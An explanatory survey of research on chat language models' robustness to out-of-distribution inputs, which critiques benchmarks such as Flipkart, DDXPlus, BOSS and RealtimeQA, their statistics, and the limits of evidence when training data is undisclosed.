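# How robust chat language models are to inputs unlike their training data: findings and limits of the evidence

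## What counts as an input unlike a chat model's training data

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. People give these models hotel reviews, contracts, misspelt questions and half-finished code, much of which differs from the models' training data. Robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly when inputs differ in this way. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a model's accuracy (its share of correct answers) on a set of ordinary questions with its accuracy on a set of unusual ones.

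The comparison requires a definition of "unusual", which is hard to give for a chat model because developers train these models on a large part of the public web and seldom disclose which part.

### Distributions and shifts

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of a chat model on unfamiliar data, gives the example of a simpler program, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. The classifier is trained on reviews of household appliances and then used on reviews of hotels. Appliance reviews mention leaks, noise and warranties, while hotel reviews mention breakfast, staff and the view. A dataset's distribution is how often different inputs, and their correct answers, occur in it. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it processes in use or in a test. Hotel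 reviews are out-of-distribution (OOD) for this classifier because they are rare in or absent from its training data. A new dishwasher review is in-distribution, even though the classifier has never processed that text.

For decades, researchers in language processing mostly tested models on data similar to their training data. They split one collection of examples at random, trained on one part and tested on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, describes how scores on GLUE, a popular collection of English tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Other studies then found that models with top scores relied on shortcuts. In one common task, a model has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first or contradicts it. Models got many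 answers right from the second sentence alone, partly because it so often contained a negation when it contradicted the first. Such a shortcut keeps working on any random split of the collection but can fail on data from another source.

Symbols make the kinds of shift easier to separate. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of a pair then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

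P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and test while P(y | x) stays the same. Hotel reviews are mostly an example of this, since the vocabulary changes but "a complete waste of money" is negative about both a kettle and a suite. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same words call for a different answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. When both probabilities change at once, they call it full shift.

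Names for these shifts vary. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also call a change in P(y | x) "semantic shift", while Hupkes and colleagues call it "label shift". The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) instead uses "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is while P(x | y) stays fixed.

With a chat model, the kind of shift also depends on what the request contains. If the request states that the review is about mascara, that statement is part of x, so the ambiguity disappears and at most a covariate shift remains. Adding such context does not remove every concept shift. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" has changed many times, and a model can only have learned the answers from before its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.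 Conventions also differ. The thesis mentions professional translators who follow slightly different rules, so that one sentence has several "correct" translations. In such cases a low score may not reflect a flaw in the model. Hupkes and colleagues observe that when training and test data give contradictory answers to the same input, it is unclear what good behaviour would be.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift gives no fixed value when a test contains inputs that could not have occurred in training. That definition averages, over the inputs, the gap between the correct answers in the training data and in the test data. But for inputs with zero probability in training, any value of P(y | x) is compatible with the training distribution, so the average can be almost anything. The paper's alternative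 pairs test inputs mainly with similar training inputs and compares the answers within each pair. This method works from samples, so it requires a sample of the training data.

### What "the training distribution" can mean

Developers train a chat model in stages, each with its own data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent case in unusual detail. In pretraining, the largest of the team's six models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Mid-training continued this task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, reasoning and instructions. Finally, post-training combined reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts and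 training favours the successful ones, with further training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Instruction tuning is the later stage of training in which a model learns from example requests and good replies.

When a study calls an input out-of-distribution (OOD), the label may mean that the input is unlike the model's pretraining text. An input is OOD in this sense only if little or nothing like it occurs among trillions of tokens. Hotel reviews are almost certainly not OOD in this sense, because the web is full of them.

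An input may instead be called unlike the training data because it differs from the requests used in instruction tuning. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies measurable changes between those requests and the ones users send after a model's release. An input can be unusual in this sense even if its subject is common on the web, because few instruction-tuning requests ask about the subject in the same way.

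Researchers may also call a dataset out-of-distribution (OOD) because it differs from the training part of one benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and many benchmarks have one part for training and another for testing. The label is sound for a small model that learned the task only from that training part. It is much less informative for a chat model, which may have had no special training on that part and may have been pretrained on the other dataset. Wang and colleagues ruled out GLUE-X, a benchmark that pairs GLUE training sets with OOD test sets, because ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE.

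The distinction between pretraining text and instruction data is becoming less clear. The pretraining data of *K2-Horizon* includes a 159-gigabyte set of instruction-following examples and similar material. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added instructions and written-out reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for later training stages.

Calling a model robust means little without specifying what it is robust relative to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

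### Why evaluators assume a shift they cannot check

Outsiders cannot find out how a test relates to the training data for most widely used chat models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that developers reported the overlap between training data and tests for nine. They released the training data for four of these models and published their method and overlap statistics for the other five.

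Later audits give no sign of a general improvement. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed this overlap. The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though the index also changed its criteria and its list of companies. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights. None met the full requirement on overlap, which is strict and gives no credit to developers who report figures for only a few benchmarks. Only three met the requirement to disclose which subject areas the training text covers. Fourteen of the 41 releases include training code and data resources that let outsiders investigate for themselves, but the models behind the most popular chat services are not among them.

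European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content on a fixed template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. These summaries are of limited use to evaluators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one large dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It dates OpenAI's own crawling to roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and the latest data collection to no later than 6 August 2026. Conversations from products such as ChatGPT may also be used in training, subject to users' settings. A benchmark available online in early 2026, or a question someone once pasted into ChatGPT, might therefore be in the data, but the summary does not show whether either is. Other developers are no more forthcoming. The AI Accountability Lab evaluated 38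 such summaries in the summer of 2026, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version.

Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without establishing how their test data relates to the training data. The share of such studies rose in the years before their 2022 review, and they suspect that the main cause is the use of huge, often private training collections. Four years later, Seegmiller and Preum made the same complaint about robustness studies.

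Results on a supposedly unfamiliar test set are ambiguous if no one has checked how it differs from the training data. A high score may reflect robustness or contamination, which means that the training data included test questions or near copies of them. If the score is low, the inputs may be unfamiliar, or the questions may simply be harder. For example, hotel reviews could be more ambivalent than appliance reviews, in which case even a classifier trained on hotel reviews would do worse on them.

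One way around this problem is to use questions written after the model was trained. Another is to train a model oneself. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain essentially no typos, then put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words in its input. Typos are almost certainly OOD for that model. However, the experiment is less relevant to models trained on trillions of tokens of web text, which contains a great many typos, because these models may react to typos quite differently.

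### Shifted inputs and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for because it fools the model. Wang and colleagues give the case of a malicious user who adds noise to a fake news story so that it slips past a detector. In their formulas, f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and δ is a change to the input no larger than some limit ε. An adversarial test looks at

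average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over all |δ| ≤ ε, of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

and an OOD test looks at

average over distributions e of [ the average, over (x, y) drawn from e, of ℓ(f(x), y) ]

In an adversarial test, the evaluator looks for the worst change they can find to each input, whereas an OOD test uses inputs as they come from some other source. Typos can appear in either kind of test. If an evaluator adds typos at random, the change is a perturbation (a controlled change to a test input), and the result estimates how well the model handles careless typing. If the evaluator tries a thousand typos and keeps the one that flips the answer, the result estimates how often an attacker with a thousand tries could succeed, which is different from the error rate ordinary users would see.

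Adversarial inputs can also be out-of-distribution (OOD). They are often strange enough to be rare in training data, and *At the Edge of Understanding* treats jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, as a form of OOD input. Adversarial inputs still need separate figures, because evaluators select them by their effect on the model.

### Prompts, demonstrations and reasoning

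A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and a question but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Many chat models can write out reasoning steps, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer, sometimes in response to a short instruction in the prompt.

Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, often with an adjustable effort setting. Ettinger and colleagues used the same base to build Olmo 3 Think, which produces a reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly and is faster. Most studies from 2023 and 2024 tested models without this reasoning training, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

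The prompt is part of the input, so it affects what counts as a shift. Three hotel reviews with answers at the start of a prompt give the model information about hotel reviews, so the test differs somewhat from one without them. *From Approximation to Emergence* also counts tools, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as parts of the distribution on which an evaluator tests a language model.

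### Three ways to state a loss

Let A be accuracy on ordinary inputs and B accuracy on shifted ones. Studies state the loss in three ways:

- points lost, or the accuracy drop: A − B
- share of accuracy lost: (A − B) / A
- factor by which errors grow: (1 − B) / (1 − A)

If one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's falls from 50% to 45%, both lose 5 percentage points. The stronger model loses about 5% of its accuracy and its errors double, while the weaker model loses 10% of its accuracy and its errors rise by 10%.

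The stronger model looks more robust when measured by the share of accuracy lost but less robust when measured by the growth in errors, so a report of "a 10% drop" is hard to use unless it specifies the measure. Some figures that look like accuracy losses measure something else. The "73% average loss" in Seegmiller and Preum's abstract is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost after training on requests from a different period, user group or place than the test requests. Its rival was trained on requests that matched the test, and a third model judged the replies.

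Evaluators make their choices in a rough order, starting with the data. This may be an existing dataset that the evaluator assumes is new to the model, questions written after the model's training, reworded versions of familiar inputs, problems altered so that a remembered answer no longer works, or requests from real users. The evaluator then chooses the instructions, demonstrations and answer format, and finally what to measure, which may be accuracy, consistency across repeated tries and equivalent questions, or whether some groups of people get worse answers than others.

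## Testing on existing datasets assumed to be new to the model

The easiest way to get unusual inputs is to reuse a dataset that someone else has collected and labelled, but the evaluator then has to argue that the model did not train on it. Wang and colleagues used this approach in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, and much of their study depends on that argument.

### Product reviews and diagnoses from 2022

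ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021, so Wang and colleagues tested it on two datasets released in 2022. One contains 205,053 customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. The other, DDXPlus, contains synthetic records of about 1.3 million patients, with each patient's symptoms, medical history and actual disease. At the time, ChatGPT had no API through which programs could query it automatically, so the tests were small. The team used 331 Flipkart reviews, all between 150 and 160 characters long, and 100 randomly drawn DDXPlus records, which they translated from French with the dataset's own dictionaries.

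All the prompts were zero-shot. For Flipkart, the team asked the model whether the text was positive, neutral or negative and requested a one-word answer. For DDXPlus, they rewrote each record as a doctor-patient dialogue, told the model to imagine being an intern doctor, and asked it to pick a diagnosis from 50 options, the last of which was "cannot decide". They again requested one word, although many of the options, such as "spontaneous rib fracture", have several. Some models gave untidy answers, which the team processed by hand.

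They reported F1 scores. For one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When a dataset has several labels, an evaluator averages their F1 scores to get one overall score. The table gives the published scores and each model's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

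| Model | Parameters | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| BART-L | 407 million | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 44.5 | 0.3 |
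| BLOOM | 176 billion | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Random guessing | – | 20.0 | 4.0 |

ChatGPT came first on both datasets, but on Flipkart it tied with DeBERTa-L, which by the study's count has about 400 times fewer parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DeBERTa-L had an advantage because it can only choose among the permitted labels, while ChatGPT can write anything.

### How much of the ranking is chance

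A different 331 reviews would have produced somewhat different scores. For a plain proportion p measured on n items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If F1 were a plain proportion, ChatGPT's standard error would be 2.7 points on Flipkart and 4.0 points on DDXPlus. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value, so the margins would be roughly ±5 and ±8 points.

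The real margins are probably wider, because F1 is not a plain proportion. If the average weights every label equally, a rare label affects it as much as a common one, even though the rare label's F1 is computed from only a few items. DDXPlus is an extreme case, with 100 records across 49 diseases, or about two per disease.

The difference between two models' scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone. ChatGPT leads text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that follows instructions but was not built as a chatbot, by 3.3 points on Flipkart, with a margin of about ±7.5, and by 0.6 points on DDXPlus, with a margin of about ±11. These margins are calculated as if each model had answered a separate sample. Both answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which uses only the items that exactly one model got right, would be more precise. The Flipkart lead corresponds to about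 11 reviews. It would pass the usual 95% threshold only if there were fewer than about 30 reviews that exactly one model got right, which would require the two models to agree very closely.

So the six highest Flipkart scores, from 57.3 to 60.6, are indistinguishable. The gap of at least 12.8 points between those six models and the other four is too large to be chance. On DDXPlus, ChatGPT's 15.7-point lead over DeBERTa-L is also too large to be chance, but its 7.9-point lead over GPT-NeoX could be. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did well on DDXPlus partly because its training for conversation helped it follow the dialogue. Its 0.6-point lead over text-davinci-003 doesn't support that explanation.

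### Odd entries in the results

GPT-J and BLOOM come from different developers and differ about thirtyfold in size. Yet their scores agree to the decimal in seven of the eight columns of the full results, which include six adversarial tests. The likeliest explanation is that, in each of those tests, both models gave the same label to every item. The score of a constant answer depends only on how common that label is, so any two models that repeat it will tie exactly. (The results page that Microsoft hosts for the study has 49.7 instead of 50.0 for BLOOM on one adversarial test, which would leave six matching columns.)

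The Flipkart score of 28.0 fits this explanation. The study's overview of its datasets lists two labels for Flipkart, but the appendix and the prompt both have three. If a model always answers "positive" and a share p of the reviews is positive, its precision on that label is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 on the other two labels is zero. The average over the three labels is 28.0 if p is about 72%, which is a plausible share for a shop's reviews. This is a reconstruction, because Wang and colleagues report neither the label counts for their 331 reviews nor their averaging method.

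The score of 20.0 for random guessing is harder to explain. With two labels that count equally, random guessing would score at least 33. With three labels and 72% of examples labelled positive, it would score about 27. Twenty per cent is the accuracy of guessing among five options. The DDXPlus figure of 4% is also strange, because guessing among 50 options gives an accuracy of 2%. The study doesn't explain either number, so its remark that most models did little better than chance on DDXPlus relies on a questionable baseline. The paper's Flan-T5 row also contains an error, since according to Microsoft's page its Flipkart and DDXPlus scores belong to a different model, T0.

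The test labels also have problems. Wang and colleagues print five Flipkart reviews as examples. One begins "worst product dont buy" and describes smoke and burning, yet it is labeled positive, so ChatGPT's answer of "negative" counted as an error. Another calls the product "working fine good" and complains mainly about the packaging, but is labeled negative. Five chosen examples cannot show how common such labels are, but each mislabeled review lowers the score of a model that reads it correctly.

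### Were the data out-of-distribution at all?

Wang and colleagues concede that their datasets may not be out-of-distribution (OOD) for models like ChatGPT, because product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet. They propose calling the datasets "out-of-example", meaning that these particular items were not in ChatGPT's training data. They add that even if a model has read many older reviews, reviews from after 2021 may differ from them.

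That defence is weak for product reviews. The way people complain about products changes slowly, so the shift in P(x) between 2021 and 2022 is probably small. A dataset's release date is also a poor guide to when its texts were written, and a review in a 2022 dataset could have been on Flipkart's website for years.

A more basic gap in the study's design is that Wang and colleagues had no set of older, familiar reviews to test ChatGPT on, so they could not calculate an accuracy drop, A − B, which also requires a score on ordinary inputs. The score of 60.6 might mean that ChatGPT has particular trouble with new reviews, or that it does no better on old ones. They list a comparison with older reviews among possible future work.

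Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, reused both datasets with three newer models whose weights anyone can download. On 300 Flipkart reviews, Llama 2 scored an F1 of 79 with 7 billion parameters and 81 with 13 billion, and Mixtral scored 85. At face value, even the smallest model beat ChatGPT by about 19 points.

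The averaging method probably explains much of that. In nearly every row of Yang and colleagues' results, recall equals accuracy. This always happens when recall is averaged with each label weighted by its frequency, because each label then contributes its number of correct answers divided by the total number of items, and these fractions add up to accuracy. Such weighting raises the scores of models that do well on the most common label. If 72% of reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" gets an F1 score of 28 when labels count equally and 61 when they count by frequency. If Wang and colleagues weighted all labels equally, the two studies' F1 scores are not comparable. The samples may also differ, since Yang and colleagues found about 1,200 reviews of 150 to 160 characters, where Wang and colleagues had reported 331.

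The three models were 14%, 21% and 37% accurate on DDXPlus. Yang and colleagues then tried a longer procedure in which the model flags unusual passages, rewrites them, answers and checks its answer. Mixtral's accuracy rose from 37% to 60%, which is more than chance can explain on 100 records. The larger Llama 2 model's accuracy hardly changed, and the smaller one's fell to 5%. Mixtral can therefore look weak or fairly competent on the same records, depending on the procedure.

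Yang and colleagues assumed that both datasets were out of distribution for all three models. When one of their rewriting methods helped Mixtral on Flipkart but hurt the Llama models, they suggested that the reviews might be more familiar to Mixtral. They may be right, but they inferred the distribution shift from the same scores that were supposed to measure its effect.

### Choosing pairs of datasets: GLUE-X and BOSS

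In another line of research, researchers supply part of the training data themselves, so they know what that part contains. They fine-tune a model on one dataset (train it further on examples of a single task) and then test it on other datasets for the same task. *GLUE-X* (2023) evaluated 21 models, including GPT-3.5, on 13 out-of-distribution test sets across eight tasks and found significant drops in performance in every setting.

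Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that GLUE-X's datasets were chosen mainly for their popularity, and that the shifts in earlier studies were often too mild to be a real test. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with four datasets each. For each task, one large and varied dataset is used for training and counts as in-distribution, and the other three are used as out-of-distribution tests.

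Their choices for toxicity detection, the task of spotting abusive comments, show how the selection works. From eight candidates, they picked Civil Comments as the training set because it was by far the largest and covered many kinds of abuse. They removed two candidates whose texts were too similar to it according to SimCSE, a program that scores similarity of meaning. Two others came from Twitter, and they kept only the one with subtler abuse. Then they trained T5-large, a language model, on Civil Comments and tested it on the remaining datasets. It scored 87% on Civil Comments and 80% on a dataset called Hate Speech, so they dropped Hate Speech as too easy. It scored between 57% and 69% on the three datasets they kept. One of these, AdvCivil, is very close in meaning to Civil Comments because the team made it by adding typos and distracting sentences to similar comments.

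The last step of this selection biases later comparisons against T5. Yuan and colleagues kept datasets partly because a fine-tuned T5 model did badly on them, but they did not filter by how badly chat models did. A chat model that fails on different texts than T5 does will therefore tend to score better relative to T5 on BOSS than it would on an unfiltered collection. For one task, natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another), the fine-tuned model's scores in the comparison with chat models are the ones T5-large produced during selection.

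### A chat model beside a fine-tuned one

The best-known comparison concerns sentiment, with Amazon reviews as the training set. The OOD sets are DynaSent, which includes sentences people were asked to write to fool a sentiment classifier; SemEval, made up of tweets; and SST, made up of sentences from film reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent, from the first version of the paper (June 2023). OpenAI offered gpt-3.5-turbo to programmers as the model behind ChatGPT.

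| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 85.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, Amazon demonstrations | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, demonstrations from the test's own source | – | 79.1 | 66.8 | 75.0 |

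The small model scores 43.6 points lower on DynaSent than on Amazon, and zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo scores 11.2 points lower. These two drops do not measure the same thing, so they do not show that the chat model is about four times as robust.

For the small model, the loss has two parts. Let H be the accuracy on DynaSent of a similar model that had trained on DynaSent. Then

A − B = (A − H) + (H − B)

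The first part reflects how much harder DynaSent is, even for a model trained for it. The second comes from having trained on different data. gpt-3.5-turbo was not trained specifically on Amazon reviews. Its training data may have included millions of them, along with tweets, film reviews and much else, or even the test sets themselves. Its 11.2-point loss is therefore only the difference between its scores on two tests, and could come entirely from one test being harder.

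DynaSent is probably harder than the Amazon test, partly because some of its sentences were included for having fooled a classifier. Yuan and colleagues also made the Amazon test easier by leaving out two- and four-star reviews, which are presumably the hardest to classify. They labelled the remaining one-, three- and five-star reviews as negative, neutral and positive.

Their experiment with demonstrations also makes unfamiliarity a less likely cause of most of the gap. If gpt-3.5-turbo did poorly on DynaSent because the texts were unfamiliar, a few solved examples from DynaSent should help more than a few from Amazon. They did, but only by 1.9 points, and the model remained 8.7 points below its score on Amazon with Amazon demonstrations. Across the ten OOD datasets where the team could compare both sources, examples from the test's own source gave gpt-3.5-turbo a higher score on six, often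 by very little, and text-davinci-003 a higher score on three. The clearest gain was on NewsQA, which asks questions about news articles, where gpt-3.5-turbo's score rose from 50.4 to 56.6. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a few examples may be too few to convey what is peculiar about a dataset.

Some results in BOSS cannot be read as accuracy drops for a chat model. Zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo scored 76.1 on Civil Comments and 80.6 on AdvCivil, so it did better on the supposedly shifted comments. On the same two datasets, T0-3B scored 10.6 and 80.9, while LLaMA-7B with demonstrations scored 89.7 and 20.2. The two models' scores are nearly reversed, as they would be if T0-3B called almost everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost everything harmless, and toxic comments were rare in Civil Comments and common in AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B's apparent loss of 69.5 points would then come from the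 different mix of labels and have little to do with how well it handles typos.

The wider results are also more even than the sentiment table suggests. Yuan and colleagues conclude that large language models do better on most OOD datasets, while small fine-tuned models do better on in-distribution data. Zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo lost to the small models on all five in-distribution datasets and beat them on eight of the 15 OOD datasets. Its OOD losses included all three tests of finding names in text and two of the three reading tests.

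Even the eight wins do not show that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, because the chat model was also far larger and trained on far more text. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) controls for these differences by applying both methods to the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples. The two methods often gave similar results, and for the models and datasets in the study, fine-tuning often generalised better. The BOSS figures do support the narrower conclusion that a small model trained to classify sentiment on Amazon reviews alone can be close to useless on other text, and that in 2023 a general chat model was the safer choice for sentiment in unfamiliar sources.

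Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of their datasets are OOD for large language models, and that contamination, the main confounder, may inflate the scores. The only shift they consider confirmed for such models is a shift in time, and testing it would require data released after the model's training data was collected.

### Predicting one accuracy from the other

Models that score higher on ordinary data usually score higher on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the two scores against each other for many image models, on tasks that included recognising everyday objects, land use in satellite pictures, and wildlife. For most shifts, the points lay close to a line regardless of the model's design, the size of its training set or how long it was trained. The relation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and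 for a set of tissue slides.

This regularity suggests a fairer measure than the raw accuracy drop. If most models with 90% on ordinary data reach 70% on shifted data, a model with 90% and 80% has done something the others have not. Effective robustness is this surplus:

effective robustness = B − β(A)

where β(A) is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy A. A model that merely improves on everything moves along the line and gains no effective robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that most techniques for making image models robust gave no surplus on natural shifts of this kind. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data than the standard set, though not every model with more data showed a surplus.

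By this measure gpt-3.5-turbo looks unusually robust on BOSS, but this could be simply because it trained on different data from the small models. It scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent. The small model with 90.9% on Amazon reached only 47.4% on DynaSent, and one with 85.6% on Amazon would presumably do no better, so the chat model's surplus would be at least 27 points. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) examined a similar surplus in image models related to CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures on the web. These models had seemed unusually robust next to models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Earlier work had used ImageNet as the only ordinary test. That favours the models trained on it, so it is a poor measure of how good the CLIP-like models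 are in general. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on several ordinary test sets, which together covered the training data of all the models, the surplus shrank.

Amazon reviews have the same defect as a standard of comparison for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fixing it requires adding test sets that represent the model's own training data, which outsiders cannot do when that data is secret.

The straight line itself is less dependable for text than for images. Yuan and colleagues plotted fine-tuned models of varying strength and found three patterns:

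- On many pairs of datasets, OOD accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy.
- On others it rose slowly up to a turning point and steeply afterwards. Their explanation is that models first learn shortcuts peculiar to the training set and only later learn the task itself.
- On pairs from natural language inference, OOD accuracy mostly fell at first and then recovered. They suspect that models of middling strength are best at exploiting a distraction, such as counting the words that two sentences share, which stronger models learn to ignore.

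They found that models that did better on the original comments in Civil Comments did worse on the altered ones in AdvCivil, the opposite of the usual relation. They attribute this to greater reliance on shortcuts, which raises the first score and lowers the second. A trend fitted to weak models can therefore wrongly predict how strong ones will perform, even when the training data is known.

Wang and colleagues cite the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance to explain why OpenAI's models did well on Flipkart and DDXPlus, and later remark that the correlation can also be negative. Their experiment is not evidence for a positive or a negative correlation, because it has no in-distribution scores to compare with the scores on these datasets.

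### What became of these test sets

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that further work on several popular training and test splits is unlikely to reveal much about OOD robustness. But the models it tested still showed major weaknesses on groups of subtly different questions with different correct answers.

Two surveys show that the method was still unsettled in 2025. *Robustness in Large Language Models* still presents BOSS as a notable benchmark and describes its selection of datasets on which a baseline model performs worse as a strength. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* acknowledges that OOD test data are hard to construct for models trained on so much text. But its list of OOD benchmarks includes JEEBench, which tests mathematical and logical reasoning with difficult problems, and SafeText, which is about everyday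 physical dangers. Neither subject is rare on the web, and a problem is not OOD just because it is difficult.

Newer evaluations more often generate their own shifted questions. *ThinkBench* (2025) generates OOD versions of reasoning problems and compares each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. Every model did at least somewhat worse on the OOD versions, including the reasoning models o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were generally more accurate and more robust. The original questions provide the ordinary baseline that Wang and colleagues lacked, although a generated question can still be harder than its source.

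The scores from Flipkart, DDXPlus and BOSS come from models that are now several generations old, and running current models on the same datasets would not bring the tests up to date. Flipkart and DDXPlus counted as new in 2023 because they appeared after ChatGPT's training data ended. Both have now been public for more than three years, so a current model may well have trained on them.

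## Testing on questions written after the model was trained

A model's training data cannot contain text written after the developer stopped collecting data. An outsider can check this by comparing the text's date with the collection cutoff, so time is the one distribution shift that is nearly guaranteed even when the training data is secret.

Questions written after a model's stated knowledge cutoff may still be in its training data, because the stated cutoff is often approximate. It is safer to use questions written after the release date of a fixed model version. A model with web search can also look up answers it didn't learn in training.

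Questions written after a model was trained can test two separate things. Questions about recent events test what the model does when it lacks the knowledge, and the best reply is often to decline. New exam questions or arithmetic problems test whether a skill carries over to questions the model cannot have memorised. A new school problem about sharing apples is hardly out-of-distribution (OOD), since the web is full of similar ones. If a model does worse on such problems and they are no harder than the old ones, then A, the score on the familiar questions, is the doubtful number in the accuracy drop A − B, because contamination may have inflated it.

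### News from 2020 and news from 2023

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) assessed the trustworthiness of fixed March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested OOD robustness with rewritten sentences, unfamiliar demonstrations and recent news. The news test used multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a collection based on outlets such as CNN and USA Today. They treated all 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution and 263 questions from 6 January to 10 March 2023 as OOD. GPT-4's knowledge of events generally ended in September 2021, well before the period the OOD questions came from.

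The study reports accuracy over all questions, the refusal rate, and accuracy over only the questions that the model answered, which it calls "meaningful accuracy". The three are linked:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answering

For GPT-4 on the 2023 questions, this gives (1 − 0.7262) × 0.7361 = 0.2015, which matches the published accuracy of 20.15%. The percentages can be converted back into counts because the number of questions is known. The lower half of the table comes from a second run that added "I don't know" as an option to every question.

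| Questions | Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3.5 | 628 | 91 | 136 | 73.45% | 87.34% |
| 2020 | GPT-4 | 662 | 67 | 126 | 77.43% | 90.81% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 117 | 52 | 94 | 44.49% | 69.23% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 53 | 19 | 191 | 20.15% | 73.61% |
| 2020, extra option | GPT-3.5 | 598 | 140 | 117 | 69.94% | 81.03% |
| 2020, extra option | GPT-4 | 520 | 21 | 314 | 60.82% | 96.12% |
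| 2023, extra option | GPT-3.5 | 85 | 45 | 133 | 32.32% | 65.38% |
| 2023, extra option | GPT-4 | 25 | 4 | 234 | 9.51% | 86.21% |

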